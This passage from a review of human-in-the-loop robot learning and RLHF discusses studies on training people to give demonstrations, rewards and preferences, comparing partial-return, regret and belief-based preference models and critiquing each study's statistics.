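The groups are too small to draw strong conclusions from any single difference, but only one person in the video group called for technical support, compared with four in the tutorial group and eight with the manual alone. The video also cut the average time to program the first skill from 12 minutes to four, although people had already spent about six minutes on the video. Counting that time, both groups took about 31 minutes over the whole session. Cakmak and Takayama suspect that the video's effect may be superficial and that trial and error ultimately plays an important role.

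All ten people watched the whole video, but only two finished the written tutorial. The robot often misheard commands, and step-by-step instructions are hard to follow once a step has gone wrong. Cakmak and Takayama suggest letting the robot run the tutorial, so that it knows which step the person is on. *Training End-Users to Program Industrial Robots*, a later study with 79 people, supports making tutorials interactive. Interactive tutorials led to more correct programs in less time than video tutorials did, although people used a different robot and programmed it with blocks on a screen.

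Cakmak and Takayama's robot only replayed the poses it had recorded, so anyone who could work the controls could program it. A robot that has to generalise from a few demonstrations also needs a teacher who knows which ones to give.

### Knowing the learner

One way to provide this knowledge is to explain how the learner works. Cakmak and Thomaz cite an experiment in which people trained a recommendation system over five days, after a 30-minute introduction. Those who had learned more about how the system worked were better at getting it to match their preferences.

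Cakmak and Thomaz argue that a session of 10 to 20 minutes is too short to explain the algorithm, and that people would still have to work out a good lesson for themselves.

Giving people rules instead does not always help. In another of Sena and Howard's experiments, 30 people with no robotics background taught a small robot to move through a maze from anywhere in a starting zone. They measured teaching efficiency as the share of 140 starting points from which the robot succeeded, divided by the number of demonstrations. Each person taught under three conditions: with no feedback, with a picture of the robot's predicted paths (green for success, red for failure), and with the picture plus rules. The rules were to start anywhere, stay within 4 cm of that point until green paths surrounded it, then work outwards to where there was most red.

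Median efficiency was 7.6% with no feedback, 13.4% with the picture and 14% with the picture and rules. The picture made a significant difference, but adding the rules made no further significant difference (p = 0.80). The picture raised the median by 76%, although Sena and Howard report an improvement of about 180%. The rules may have added so little because people could already see where the robot was failing.

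For *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019) watched six experienced people build text classifiers at Microsoft. The experts began with clear examples, moved on to articles the classifier labeled with low confidence, and then looked for ones it would misclassify. The researchers turned these habits into prompts and had 24 novices build classifiers for travel articles in 45 minutes, some with the prompts and some without. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of selected articles that are relevant with the share of relevant articles that are selected (1 is perfect). The median was 0.240 with prompts and 0.224 without, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.34).

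All the novices had watched about 15 minutes of training videos and passed a quiz, so they may have had little left to learn from the prompts. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Wall and colleagues also copied what experts did without first testing which habits made the classifiers better, whereas Cakmak and Thomaz, in the face experiments, worked out what their learner needed.

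### Practice with correction

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, combined knowledge of the learner with practice. Twenty people used a slider to reward a robot arm for movements shown on a screen, so that it would learn to reach a target. A lesson consisted of eight rewards, the minimum this learner needed. The robot's algorithm added up future rewards, and the ideal reward for each movement was

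−0.01 × (distance² + movement²),

where distance is how far the arm is from the target before it moves, and both are in millimetres.

Suppose the arm is 40 mm from the target and moves 30 mm. The ideal reward is −0.01 × (1,600 + 900) = −25, whether the arm moves towards the target or directly away from it. The direction affects only later rewards. Moving towards the target leaves the arm 10 mm away, so the distance penalty at the next step is 1 point. Moving away leaves it 70 mm away, and the penalty is 49 points. The algorithm takes these later penalties into account, so the trainer should not include them in the current reward. Most people would presumably want to reward the arm for moving towards the target, so they need to know how this learner works.

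Half the participants, the guided group, practised with a second bar on the screen that showed the ideal reward beside their own. The other half, the control group, did the same exercises without it. The exercises varied the direction of the movement, then the distance from the target, then the size of the movement, and finally mixed them. After practice, the error in the guided group's rewards was 83% lower than before, and the error in the robot's path was 89% lower (p = 0.013). The control group did not improve significantly.

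Researchers can show people the ideal reward only for tasks where they already know it, and those tasks do not need a human trainer, so the practice is useful only if it transfers to other tasks. When participants taught the robot to reach a line instead of a point, a task they had not practised with guidance, the guided group's reward error fell by 64%. The researchers report this as highly significant, but the p-value is too small for a Wilcoxon test on ten people. They probably counted each reward separately, which would overstate the certainty. The robot's path error fell by 70%, which the abstract presents as an improvement, but the change was not significant (p = 0.27). People seem to have carried over what they learned about giving rewards, but the experiment does not establish that the robot benefited.

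The evidence is stronger for demonstrations. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, first used simulations to find out what kind of demonstration their robot learned from best. The robot later grasped an object in 87.5% of attempts when the demonstrations all used a similar path, grip and timing, but in 10% or fewer when any one of these varied. Every demonstration completed the task, so a person watching would have had no obvious reason to call the varied ones bad.

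The researchers then trained ten novices to give consistent demonstrations. An augmented-reality headset showed them a corridor to follow, whether their grip was at the right angle, and whether they were moving too fast. They practised on a prism 90 times, while ten other novices practised as often without these cues. Both groups then gave new demonstrations without cues, and the researchers trained a new policy on each person's set. The table shows how often the real robot succeeded.

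| Task | Guided practice | Unguided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lift the prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lift a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lift a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Put two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Two months later: reach around an obstacle | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Two months later: grasp five kinds of fruit | 84.6% | 45.6% |

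The guided group had not practised with cues on any task except the prism, and nobody had a refresher before the two-month test. The gains therefore transferred to new objects and lasted. However, each group had only ten people, and the study used one robot and one learning algorithm. Another ten novices used a different system that warned them about speed, collisions and other problems while they recorded their demonstrations. Their robots succeeded in only 20% of attempts with the prism and 27% with the cube. The two systems also gave people different information, so this does not prove that training beforehand is better than live help.

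People improved little through practice without correction in any of these studies. The control group did not improve after ninety unguided demonstrations, and Sena and Howard found no overall improvement when their horticultural workers taught the same task three times. Trial and error may work better for learning the controls because a robot responds to a command at once, whereas the effect of poor demonstrations appears only after the robot has learned from them. Even then, it is hard to tell which demonstrations caused the problem.

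Good guidance also depends on the learner. Cakmak and Thomaz told people to make their examples of a concept as different as possible, while Sun and colleagues trained people to do the task the same way each time. Each instruction suited its learner, so a trainer who switches to a different kind of learner may have to unlearn old habits. None of these studies tested such a switch, and the two-month follow-up covered only demonstrations, not rewards.

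## Getting people's preferences to fit the learner's model of them

Two trainers can compare the same pair of segments carefully and still judge them by different criteria. Of two clips of a delivery van, one person might pick the clip in which the van earned more, and another the clip in which it drove more sensibly. The algorithm receives only the choice, so it may learn the wrong reward function if people don't choose the way its preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to choose in line with the model.

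### Three ways to score a segment

The three preference models in their experiments share one choice rule. Each segment gets a score, and the probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The models differ only in what they use as the score.

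The partial return model is the most common, and Christiano and colleagues used it. It adds up the rewards within the segment:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

regret = sum over all steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

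V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onward, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it takes action a first. Lower regret is better, so the score is minus the regret. Each step's regret is the negative of the advantage in MacGlashan and colleagues' formula, except that it compares the action with the best policy instead of the agent's current one.

The third model uses the change in expected return, which combines what the agent earned with how much its prospects improved or worsened:

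change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

Suppose a van is six moves from its destination, with no coins along the way. The van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for arriving, so the most it can score is 50 − 6 = 44. In segment A, it drives two squares away from the destination, picks up a coin on the second square and comes back one square. In segment B, it drives three squares towards the destination.

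| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves left at the end | 7 | 3 |
| Most it can still earn | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (−2 + 43) = 3 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |
| Change in expected return | −2 + 43 − 44 = −3 | −3 + 47 − 44 = 0 |

A person chooses A with probability 0.73 under partial return and 0.05 under regret. Most people would presumably choose B, and an algorithm that assumes partial return could fit this choice only by lowering its estimate of the reward for coins or raising its estimate for the squares in B.

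Regret and change in expected return agree here because each move always has the same result. They can disagree when results depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues' paper, an agent can refuse a gamble and get nothing, or accept it and have an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is worth half a point on average, so accepting is the better decision.

| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
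|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts and wins | 11 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Accepts and loses | −10 | 0 | −10.5 |

If the prize drops to 9 points, refusing becomes the better decision. Partial return and change in expected return still rank winning first, refusing second and losing last. If people always chose the segment that scored higher on one of these measures, their choices would be the same for both prizes, and no amount of data would show the algorithm whether to gamble. Ranking the segments by regret gives a different order for each prize. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret always reveal which policies are best, and that choices based on partial return sometimes do not.

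Partial return has a similar problem in tasks that can end early. Adding 2 points to the reward for every move gives any two three-move segments 6 more points each, so the difference between them stays the same and people's choices don't change. But the van now earns a point for every ordinary move and does best by never arriving. The algorithm can rule out this reward function only with pairs in which one segment ends sooner than the other.

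### Changing the model or the people

Even without help, people's preferences seem to fit regret better than partial return. Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a delivery game like the one above and collected 1,812 choices. They measured fit by the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Lower is better, and a model that always gave 50% would score 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57%. Regret therefore described people better, but neither model described them well. The game had no randomness, so the result supports change in expected return as much as regret. Both models assume that people know the best the agent could do, but real trainers may expect less of it.

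Assuming the wrong preference model does not always ruin the result. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. The algorithm looks for a number for each step that gives the preferred segments higher totals. The numbers it finds are the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still behaves correctly, because only the best actions avoid a negative reward. But if errors in the estimates give a loop of steps a positive total, the agent may repeat that loop forever.

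One remedy is to give the algorithm the regret model. In one of the untrained control groups in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, regret correctly predicted 69% of the choices, compared with 54% for partial return. But the researchers point out that no model will match people's preferences perfectly, and that partial return is simpler to use. To calculate regret, an algorithm needs the best achievable total reward from each state. This depends on the reward function it is still learning, so it has to keep updating its estimates.

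### What the experiments measured

Participants learned the rules of the delivery game and drove the van around practice maps. They gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the trip. They lost 1 point for each ordinary square and 2 for each brick square, gained 1 for a coin, and lost 1 for a roadblock. Each person then compared 35 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or who ever preferred a segment that ended with hitting a sheep to one that did not.

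The table shows how often people's choices matched the target model, the one the researchers were steering them towards. People could also call two segments equally good, so guessing would match less than half the time. The last column compares the reward functions the algorithm learned from each group's choices using the target model. The researchers split the choices into training sets of various sizes and counted how often the learned reward function led to a near-optimal policy, meaning one that scores above 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

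| What changed | Target model | People (steered / control) | Choices matching the target (control → steered) | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Statistic on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
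| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

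The researchers judged the last column by comparing graphs and did not test those differences for significance. They did test fit, but counted every choice as a separate observation, which makes the results look more certain than they are when only nine or ten people produced all of a group's choices.

### Putting the statistic on screen

In the display experiment, one group saw each segment's partial return, labelled "score". Another saw each segment's regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the two totals used to calculate it. Everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. Both displays made people's preferences fit the target model significantly better (p < 0.01). The experiment is only a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires the true reward function.

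Some of the improvement in the reward functions may have come from asking more useful questions. The researchers collected choices in two stages, and in the second they used only pairs in which one segment ended early, the kind that partial return needs. This stage added 25 people to the partial return group, 22 to the regret group and only 8 to the control group, so such pairs made up 46% of the partial return group's questions but 21% of the control group's.

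People do not always follow the reward totals they are shown. In a robotics experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw the total reward of each segment as a reference for pairs they found hard to judge. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total, because a segment that scores well can still look clumsy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' participants had just learned that the goal of the game was to score well, which probably made them more likely to follow the number.

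### Training people to calculate it

The training experiment used a method that designers could apply. People in the partial return group learned to calculate the "score so far". People in the regret group learned to take that score and add the most the van could still earn, which gave the "biggest possible final score". Both segments in a pair began in the same place, so the one with the higher possible final score always had the lower regret.

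Each group practised on 18 pairs from other maps. They judged the first six without guidance. They then learned the rule, went through an example and judged six more with feedback. Before the last six, they learned what to avoid. The partial return group, for example, was told not to favour a path because the van looked likely to score more later. The main session had no feedback, but its question still named the statistic, as in "which path has the highest score so far?". The control group had no such lessons and answered "Which path do you prefer?", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question.

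Both kinds of training significantly improved fit (p < 0.01). A better grasp of the game cannot explain the whole effect, because people who trained on partial return fitted the regret model worse than the control group did. Their training therefore changed how they chose. Learning the game may still explain part of the improvement. The exclusions give some reason to suspect this, since the researchers removed 9 of 19 recruits from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

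Training people towards regret also led to better reward functions, but training them towards partial return led to worse ones, even though people followed that model much more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the worse results on the choice of pairs. They had generated most segments from random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included a segment that ended early. When they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, with answers calculated from the true reward function, partial return produced good policies more often for every group.

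The shortage of these pairs explains why partial return did badly with both groups' choices, but not why trained people's choices were less useful than untrained people's. The van example suggests a reason. An untrained person will probably choose segment B, and the algorithm will credit the squares that lead to the destination. The algorithm misreads the person's reason, but the van still reaches the destination. A person who counts only the score so far will choose A, which teaches the algorithm about the coin but not the destination. The researchers offer a related explanation for why partial return worked well with the choices of people trained on regret, but they have not tested it. They overlook the partial return group when they conclude that all the training improved the learned reward functions.

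In practice, the training has to carry over to tasks whose reward function the designer doesn't know. In a follow-up, new participants took the same delivery van lessons and then learned a space game with different rewards. In the new game, the preferences of people trained on partial return fit the partial return model significantly better than the control group's. The preferences of people trained on regret fit the regret model no better than the control group's.

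The researchers suspect fatigue. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), against 1.2 for the partial return group. They also rated their skill at working out their statistic lower, at 4.6 out of 7 against 6.0. Both differences were significant, but 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so difficulty with the calculation may have mattered more than tiredness. The researchers also note that the control group already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since untrained people already seem to do something like it.

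In the space game, both trained groups' choices led to better reward functions, even though the regret group's fit had not improved. Either the measure of fit missed something useful in these choices, or differences this large can arise by chance with ten people per group.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training people. The researchers wrote candidate questions and chose between them by ranked voting. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?". The question for partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the question for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

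The question about immediate outcomes slightly but significantly improved the fit to partial return (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making made no significant difference (p = 0.69). Slightly fewer choices matched regret than in the control group, although the researchers' summary table lists this as a rise. Both questions led to better reward functions than the control question. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, and stopped at nine per group because they could not find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the test.

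The researchers then added tunnels to the game so that regret and change in expected return would no longer be the same. A van that entered a tunnel came out of another, randomly chosen one at no extra cost. Using a tunnel made sense far from the destination but not close to it. To target change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both what the van had earned and where it ended up. To target regret, they again asked about decision-making.

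Neither question significantly improved the fit to its own target, but the question meant for change in expected return significantly improved the fit to regret. It also led to better reward functions under its intended model. The decision-making question helped only with larger training sets. A designer therefore has to test a new wording on people, because even experts who know the models can't reliably predict its effect.

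Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, direct people's attention more explicitly. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, then works out which features of the task the person did not handle consistently. If the person taught it to carry coffee but paid little attention to how close the mug came to people, the robot asks about that distance and adds, "Please focus on these features when comparing the two trajectories." The algorithm changes its preference model to match the request. It scores each segment as

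score = sum over features of β × w × φ,

where φ is the segment's value for a feature, w is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how much attention they pay to it in this comparison. The robot sets β to zero for every feature it did not ask about.

The person's answer is easier to interpret if they do as the robot asks, and the robot can draw the wrong conclusion if they don't. Suppose one path keeps the mug away from people but passes over a laptop, and another avoids the laptop but passes near people. A person who is worried about the laptop chooses the second path, and the robot infers that they like hot coffee near people. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward function, and they worked better together. As in the delivery game, participants worked from a reward function that the researchers had shown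 them.

### The objection that this is coaching

RLHF is meant to find out what people want. If a designer teaches people to prefer the path with the higher score so far and then records that they prefer it, the data may show only that they can follow instructions. Participants' ratings after the first training experiment partly support this objection. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3, but the partial return group averaged only 4.2, so some of its members were probably choosing paths they did not think were better.

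Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express a reward function, not the function itself. In the van example, the same person can truthfully say that A earned more and that B was the better decision, without any change in values. The algorithm has to know which of these the person is reporting. On this view, training people is like telling them to answer in kilometres instead of miles. The researchers also suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since preferences based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and those based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

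The reply works well for the delivery game, where everyone learned what a coin, a brick square and a sheep were worth before making any choices. But the experiments could not test the reply, because the researchers supplied the reward function and assumed that it stayed the same. They did not measure what participants valued before and after the training, and participants had little reason to feel strongly about the van. The space game had the same problem, because participants learned its rewards from the researchers too.

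People who bring their own values to a task may find the instructions harder to follow. Someone who wants a robot to move gracefully has no list of point values to add up, so "score so far" has no clear meaning for them. They might judge by whatever is easiest to count, such as speed, and the algorithm would then learn to prioritise speed over grace. The training would have changed which preferences they expressed as well as how they expressed them. Treiman and colleagues found that people kept up their new behaviour after they stopped training an AI, which is another reason for caution, although it does not show that their values had changed.

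The reply also assumes that people have a settled reward function to express. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. In one dataset they analysed, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Carelessness probably explains some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other.

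When people have no settled preference, a designer cannot claim to have left it unchanged, or rely on them to notice a change. In experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people who had compared answers for RLHF did not notice when the researchers swapped their preferences. The paper recommends having people state explicit criteria before they commit to an answer, and a preference model could supply such a criterion. Unstable preferences therefore weaken the claim that training leaves values alone, but they also give designers a reason to offer people a clear rule. It matters who chooses that rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues picked one to suit the algorithm and taught it to their participants.

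The reply could be tested on a task where people have their own tastes, such as how a robot should hand them a cup. Researchers could randomly train half the participants to choose by partial return and half by regret, then use the matching model to learn a reward function from each person's choices. If training changes only how people express their values, the two groups should end up with similar robots and be equally happy with them. If the robots differed systematically between the groups, the training would have influenced the learned reward functions, or at least one of the models would have inaccurately described how people chose.

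## What trainers believe the agent can do

The regret model assumes that trainers judge an action by what a perfect agent could go on to achieve. Most agents never become perfect, and a trainer who judges them by that standard may steer them towards plans they can't carry out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people's preferences depend on how capable they believe the agent is, and examines which belief would produce the best agent.

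### The cliff road

Their example is a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. Suppose a self-driving car loses 1 point for the time the short road takes, 3 points for the inland road, and another 100 if it falls off the cliff. A trainer compares two clips, one in which the car turns onto the cliff road and one in which it turns inland. Both clips end a moment after the turn, before anything has gone wrong, so the right answer depends on whether a perfect or a clumsy driver will drive the rest of the way.

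The belief-based preference model assumes that the trainer's choice depends on this forecast. It uses the same logistic rule as the other preference models, but scores action a in state s by B(s, a), the total reward the trainer believes the agent would collect by taking that action and then acting as well as the trainer thinks it can. If the trainer believes the agent will act perfectly from then on, the model makes the same predictions as the regret model.

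| Believed chance of falling | Value of cliff road | Value of inland road | Probability of preferring the cliff road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −3 | 0.88 |
| 1% | −2 | −3 | 0.73 |
| 5% | −6 | −3 | 0.05 |

The two roads are equally good when the chance of falling is 2%. If the car really falls 5% of the time but the trainer thinks it is perfect, the trainer will usually choose the cliff road, and the car will lose an average of 3 points per trip by taking it. The opposite mistake does less harm here, because a trainer who thinks a perfect car is clumsy sends it inland, and the car loses 2 points.

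If trainers judged segments by partial return, their beliefs about the agent wouldn't affect their choices, because the two clips earn the same reward before they end. The algorithm would then have to learn from other clips how heavily falling is penalized, and learn by practice how often the car falls. But untrained people don't seem to choose by partial return, and training them to do so has had mixed results.

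### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues compare the trainer's belief with an ideal belief, one that would produce preferences leading the agent to its best available policy. They call the gap between these beliefs "agent-labeler disagreement" and measure it as δ, the difference between the trainer's estimate of an action's value and the ideal estimate. If the car falls 5% of the time and the trainer thinks it never falls, the trainer values the cliff road at −1 instead of −6, so δ is 5.

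They derive a limit on the damage:

J ≥ J* − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the expected total reward of the policy the agent learns from this trainer, and J* is the expected total reward of the best policy. The discount factor γ is 0.9 if the agent discounts future reward by 10% per step.

Suppose that in a single decision the trainer overvalues one action by δ and so prefers it to the best one. The overvalued action is at most δ worse than the best one, because if the gap were larger, an error of δ would not have reversed their order. The same holds if the trainer instead undervalues the best action by δ. Taking the wrong action once and then following the best policy therefore loses at most δ in value.

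The learned policy may go wrong again at the next step, however. That mistake also costs at most δ, which discounting reduces to γδ. A mistake at the step after that costs at most γ²δ, and so on. The total loss is at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses at most ten times δ, but it can lose less. The car in the example makes one decision per trip and loses 3 points, less than the δ of 5. A wrong belief does damage only if it changes which action the trainer ranks first, so a trainer who underrates every action by the same amount still teaches the best policy. The bound does not account for other sources of error, such as careless answers or too few comparisons.

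The proof works only if the ideal belief is the best policy's own value function, the rewards the agent would collect by following that policy. Yet Dandekar and colleagues say that the ideal belief is not derived from the best policy. If the ideal belief only has to lead to the right policy, the bound can fail. For a car that falls 5% of the time, the true values are −3 for the inland road and −6 for the cliff road. A belief that put them at −0.03 and −0.06 would rank the roads in the same order and lead to the same policy. Suppose a trainer also values the inland road at −0.03 but values the cliff road at −0.02. The two beliefs differ by 0.04, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the bound allows a loss of 0.4 points, but the car actually loses 3. The theorem is guaranteed to hold only if δ measures errors in real reward.

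The best policy must also take the highest-valued action in every state, and some agents can't do that. For example, a car whose camera can't tell two forks apart has to turn the same way at both. If the cliff road is harmless at one fork and deadly at the other, the best policy is to turn inland at both. A trainer with perfectly accurate beliefs would still prefer the cliff road at the harmless fork. If most of the comparisons came from that fork, the car might learn to take the cliff road at both, even though δ is zero. Clumsiness alone doesn't cause this problem, because the values can include the chance of a slip.

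An extension in the paper's appendix covers several disagreements at once, but it implicitly allows only one misjudged action per state. Suppose the inland road is worth −3 and the cliff road −4.5. A trainer who misjudges only one of them by 1 point still ranks them correctly. A trainer who misjudges both by 1 point, valuing the inland road at −4 and the cliff road at −3.5, prefers the cliff road, and the car loses 1.5 points. If the car faced this choice at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, it would lose 15 points, while the formula's limit is only 10. When a trainer can misjudge two actions in the same state, the limit has to be 2δ / (1 − γ).

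### Simulated trainers and real ones

Dandekar and colleagues tested the theory with simulated trainers in a gridworld, a small map divided into squares. They controlled how noisy the agent was and what the trainer believed about it. Trainers with accurate beliefs generally produced better policies than trainers who assumed a perfect agent, except at a noise level of 0.1, where assuming a perfect agent worked better.

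The cliff road suggests one possible reason. When the car falls 1% of the time, the cliff road is the right choice. A trainer who knows about the 1% picks it with probability 0.73, but one who thinks the car is perfect picks it with probability 0.88, because the imagined gap between the roads is wider than the real one. When the number of comparisons is limited, a slightly noisy agent may therefore learn faster from an overconfident trainer than from an accurate one, at least if trainers choose by the logistic rule. A single reversal could also have happened by chance.

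The researchers then tested whether real people's preferences depend on what they believe about a driver. They recruited 259 people, showed one group a video of safe driving and another a video of unsafe driving, and compared both with a control group. The analysis covered 46 people in each of the three groups and used only the answers they were highly confident about. The preferences of the two video groups differed significantly (p = 0.015), but neither differed significantly from those of the control group.

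The result supports the basic claim that beliefs about an agent affect preferences, and it shows that a short video can change them. It doesn't show whether the safe video reassured people, the unsafe one alarmed them, or each had a small effect. The evidence is also fairly weak. Three groups give three pairs to compare, and the usual correction for that would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which the result only just passes. Using only confident answers adds uncertainty, because the videos may have changed people's confidence as well as their preferences. The further claim that more accurate beliefs lead to better policies depends on the simulations.

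### Where trainers' beliefs come from

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works and what it can do. People who have never used a robot build theirs from experience with other people and other technology, and may carry over assumptions that don't fit the robot.

*Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) tested two ways of correcting these assumptions. Its 122 participants watched videos of someone trying to teach a robot the name of a cup. The robot recognised objects only by a printed marker, understood only certain phrases, and expected each step in a fixed order. In each of three videos, the teacher broke one of these rules by turning the marker away from the camera, saying "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup", or naming the cup before showing it. Participants had to explain what had gone wrong.

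Some viewers first watched a briefing video about the robot's hardware and software. Others saw a live display of what the robot's camera had detected, which words it had recognised and what it was doing. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. Neither the briefing alone nor the display alone made a significant difference to how many errors people could explain. The third group, which got both, explained significantly more errors than any other group. Hindemith and colleagues suggest that the briefing gave people knowledge they couldn't apply without seeing the robot's current state, while the display confused people who didn't know what it meant.

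Viewers found the marker error much easier to explain than the others, perhaps because scanning a marker resembles scanning a QR code. Few people have come across a machine that accepts "This is a cup" but rejects "It is a cup". A briefing may therefore help more if it focuses on the limits that people wouldn't guess.

People find it easier to explain someone else's mistake than to avoid making their own. In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021), 81 people taught a simulated robot to recognise three areas of an apartment. They had to get the robot to follow them, lead it to the right place, and tell it they had arrived so that it would store the location. Everyone watched a video of more than eight minutes about how the robot worked. Some also completed a tutorial in which they programmed the robot's behaviour themselves,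 and some saw a live display of its decisions.

| Preparation and display | People | Taught all three areas |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 20 | 65% |
| Video and live display | 21 | 81% |
| Video and programming tutorial | 20 | 60% |
| Video, tutorial and live display | 20 | 60% |

People who succeeded scored higher on a test of how the robot worked (p = 0.027), and the researchers conclude that this knowledge improves the interaction. Their experiment gives reason to doubt this, because the tutorial raised people's scores (p = 0.006) but not their success rate. People also took the test after the teaching session, so those who succeeded may have learned more about the robot during it.

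Hindemith and colleagues reply that the tutorial taught the wrong things. It mainly helped people understand what a "behaviour" was in the robot's program, whereas successful teachers also knew more about what triggers a behaviour and how the robot chooses between behaviours. The tutorial also hindered some people. Of the 18 who failed to teach even one area, 14 were in the tutorial groups, and some of them took too long over the tutorial or never finished it. A briefing has to cover what trainers need to know to do the task, and a longer one can leave them worse off.

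Many who failed treated the robot like a chatbot, typing whatever they liked into its chat window and expecting an answer, although a button beside the window listed the commands it accepted. Others led the robot to the right place but never told it to learn the location, which a human companion might have learned without being told. People who saw the robot as less human-like were more likely to succeed, though the paper gives the p-value as 0.052 in one place and 0.016 in another. The researchers think that treating the robot as human caused the failures, but acknowledge that the failures could have changed how people saw it.

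Trainers also revise their beliefs as they watch the agent. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots and argues that teachers rely mainly on a robot's visible behaviour to judge whether it is learning. In some of the studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responses made it seem to adapt, so people changed their demonstrations and exaggerated their movements for it. A robot may also learn continuously without its teacher noticing until its behaviour changes enough to see. Dallas and colleagues used the way each study conveyed the robot's updates to infer what teachers would perceive, so the review is better evidence of how such mistakes could arise than of how common they are.

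### Telling trainers or showing them

To help trainers form accurate beliefs about the agent, a designer can tell them its limits or show them its latest behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues discuss both methods, neither of which changes the learning algorithm.

A written briefing is the better way to convey rare failures. If the car falls off the cliff on 5% of trips, a trainer who watches ten trips has a 60% chance of seeing no falls. The trainer would have to watch 59 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but can read "one trip in twenty ends in a fall" in a few seconds. But the designer has to know the failure rate to write the briefing. The researchers set the agent's noise in the gridworld themselves, but the designer of a new robot may not know what it will be able to do until someone has trained it.

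A briefing can also go out of date, and it may keep the agent from improving. Suppose the designer tells trainers that the car falls 5% of the time. They prefer the inland road, so the car stops practising on the cliff road. With more practice, it might have cut its falls to 1%, which would have made the cliff road the better choice.

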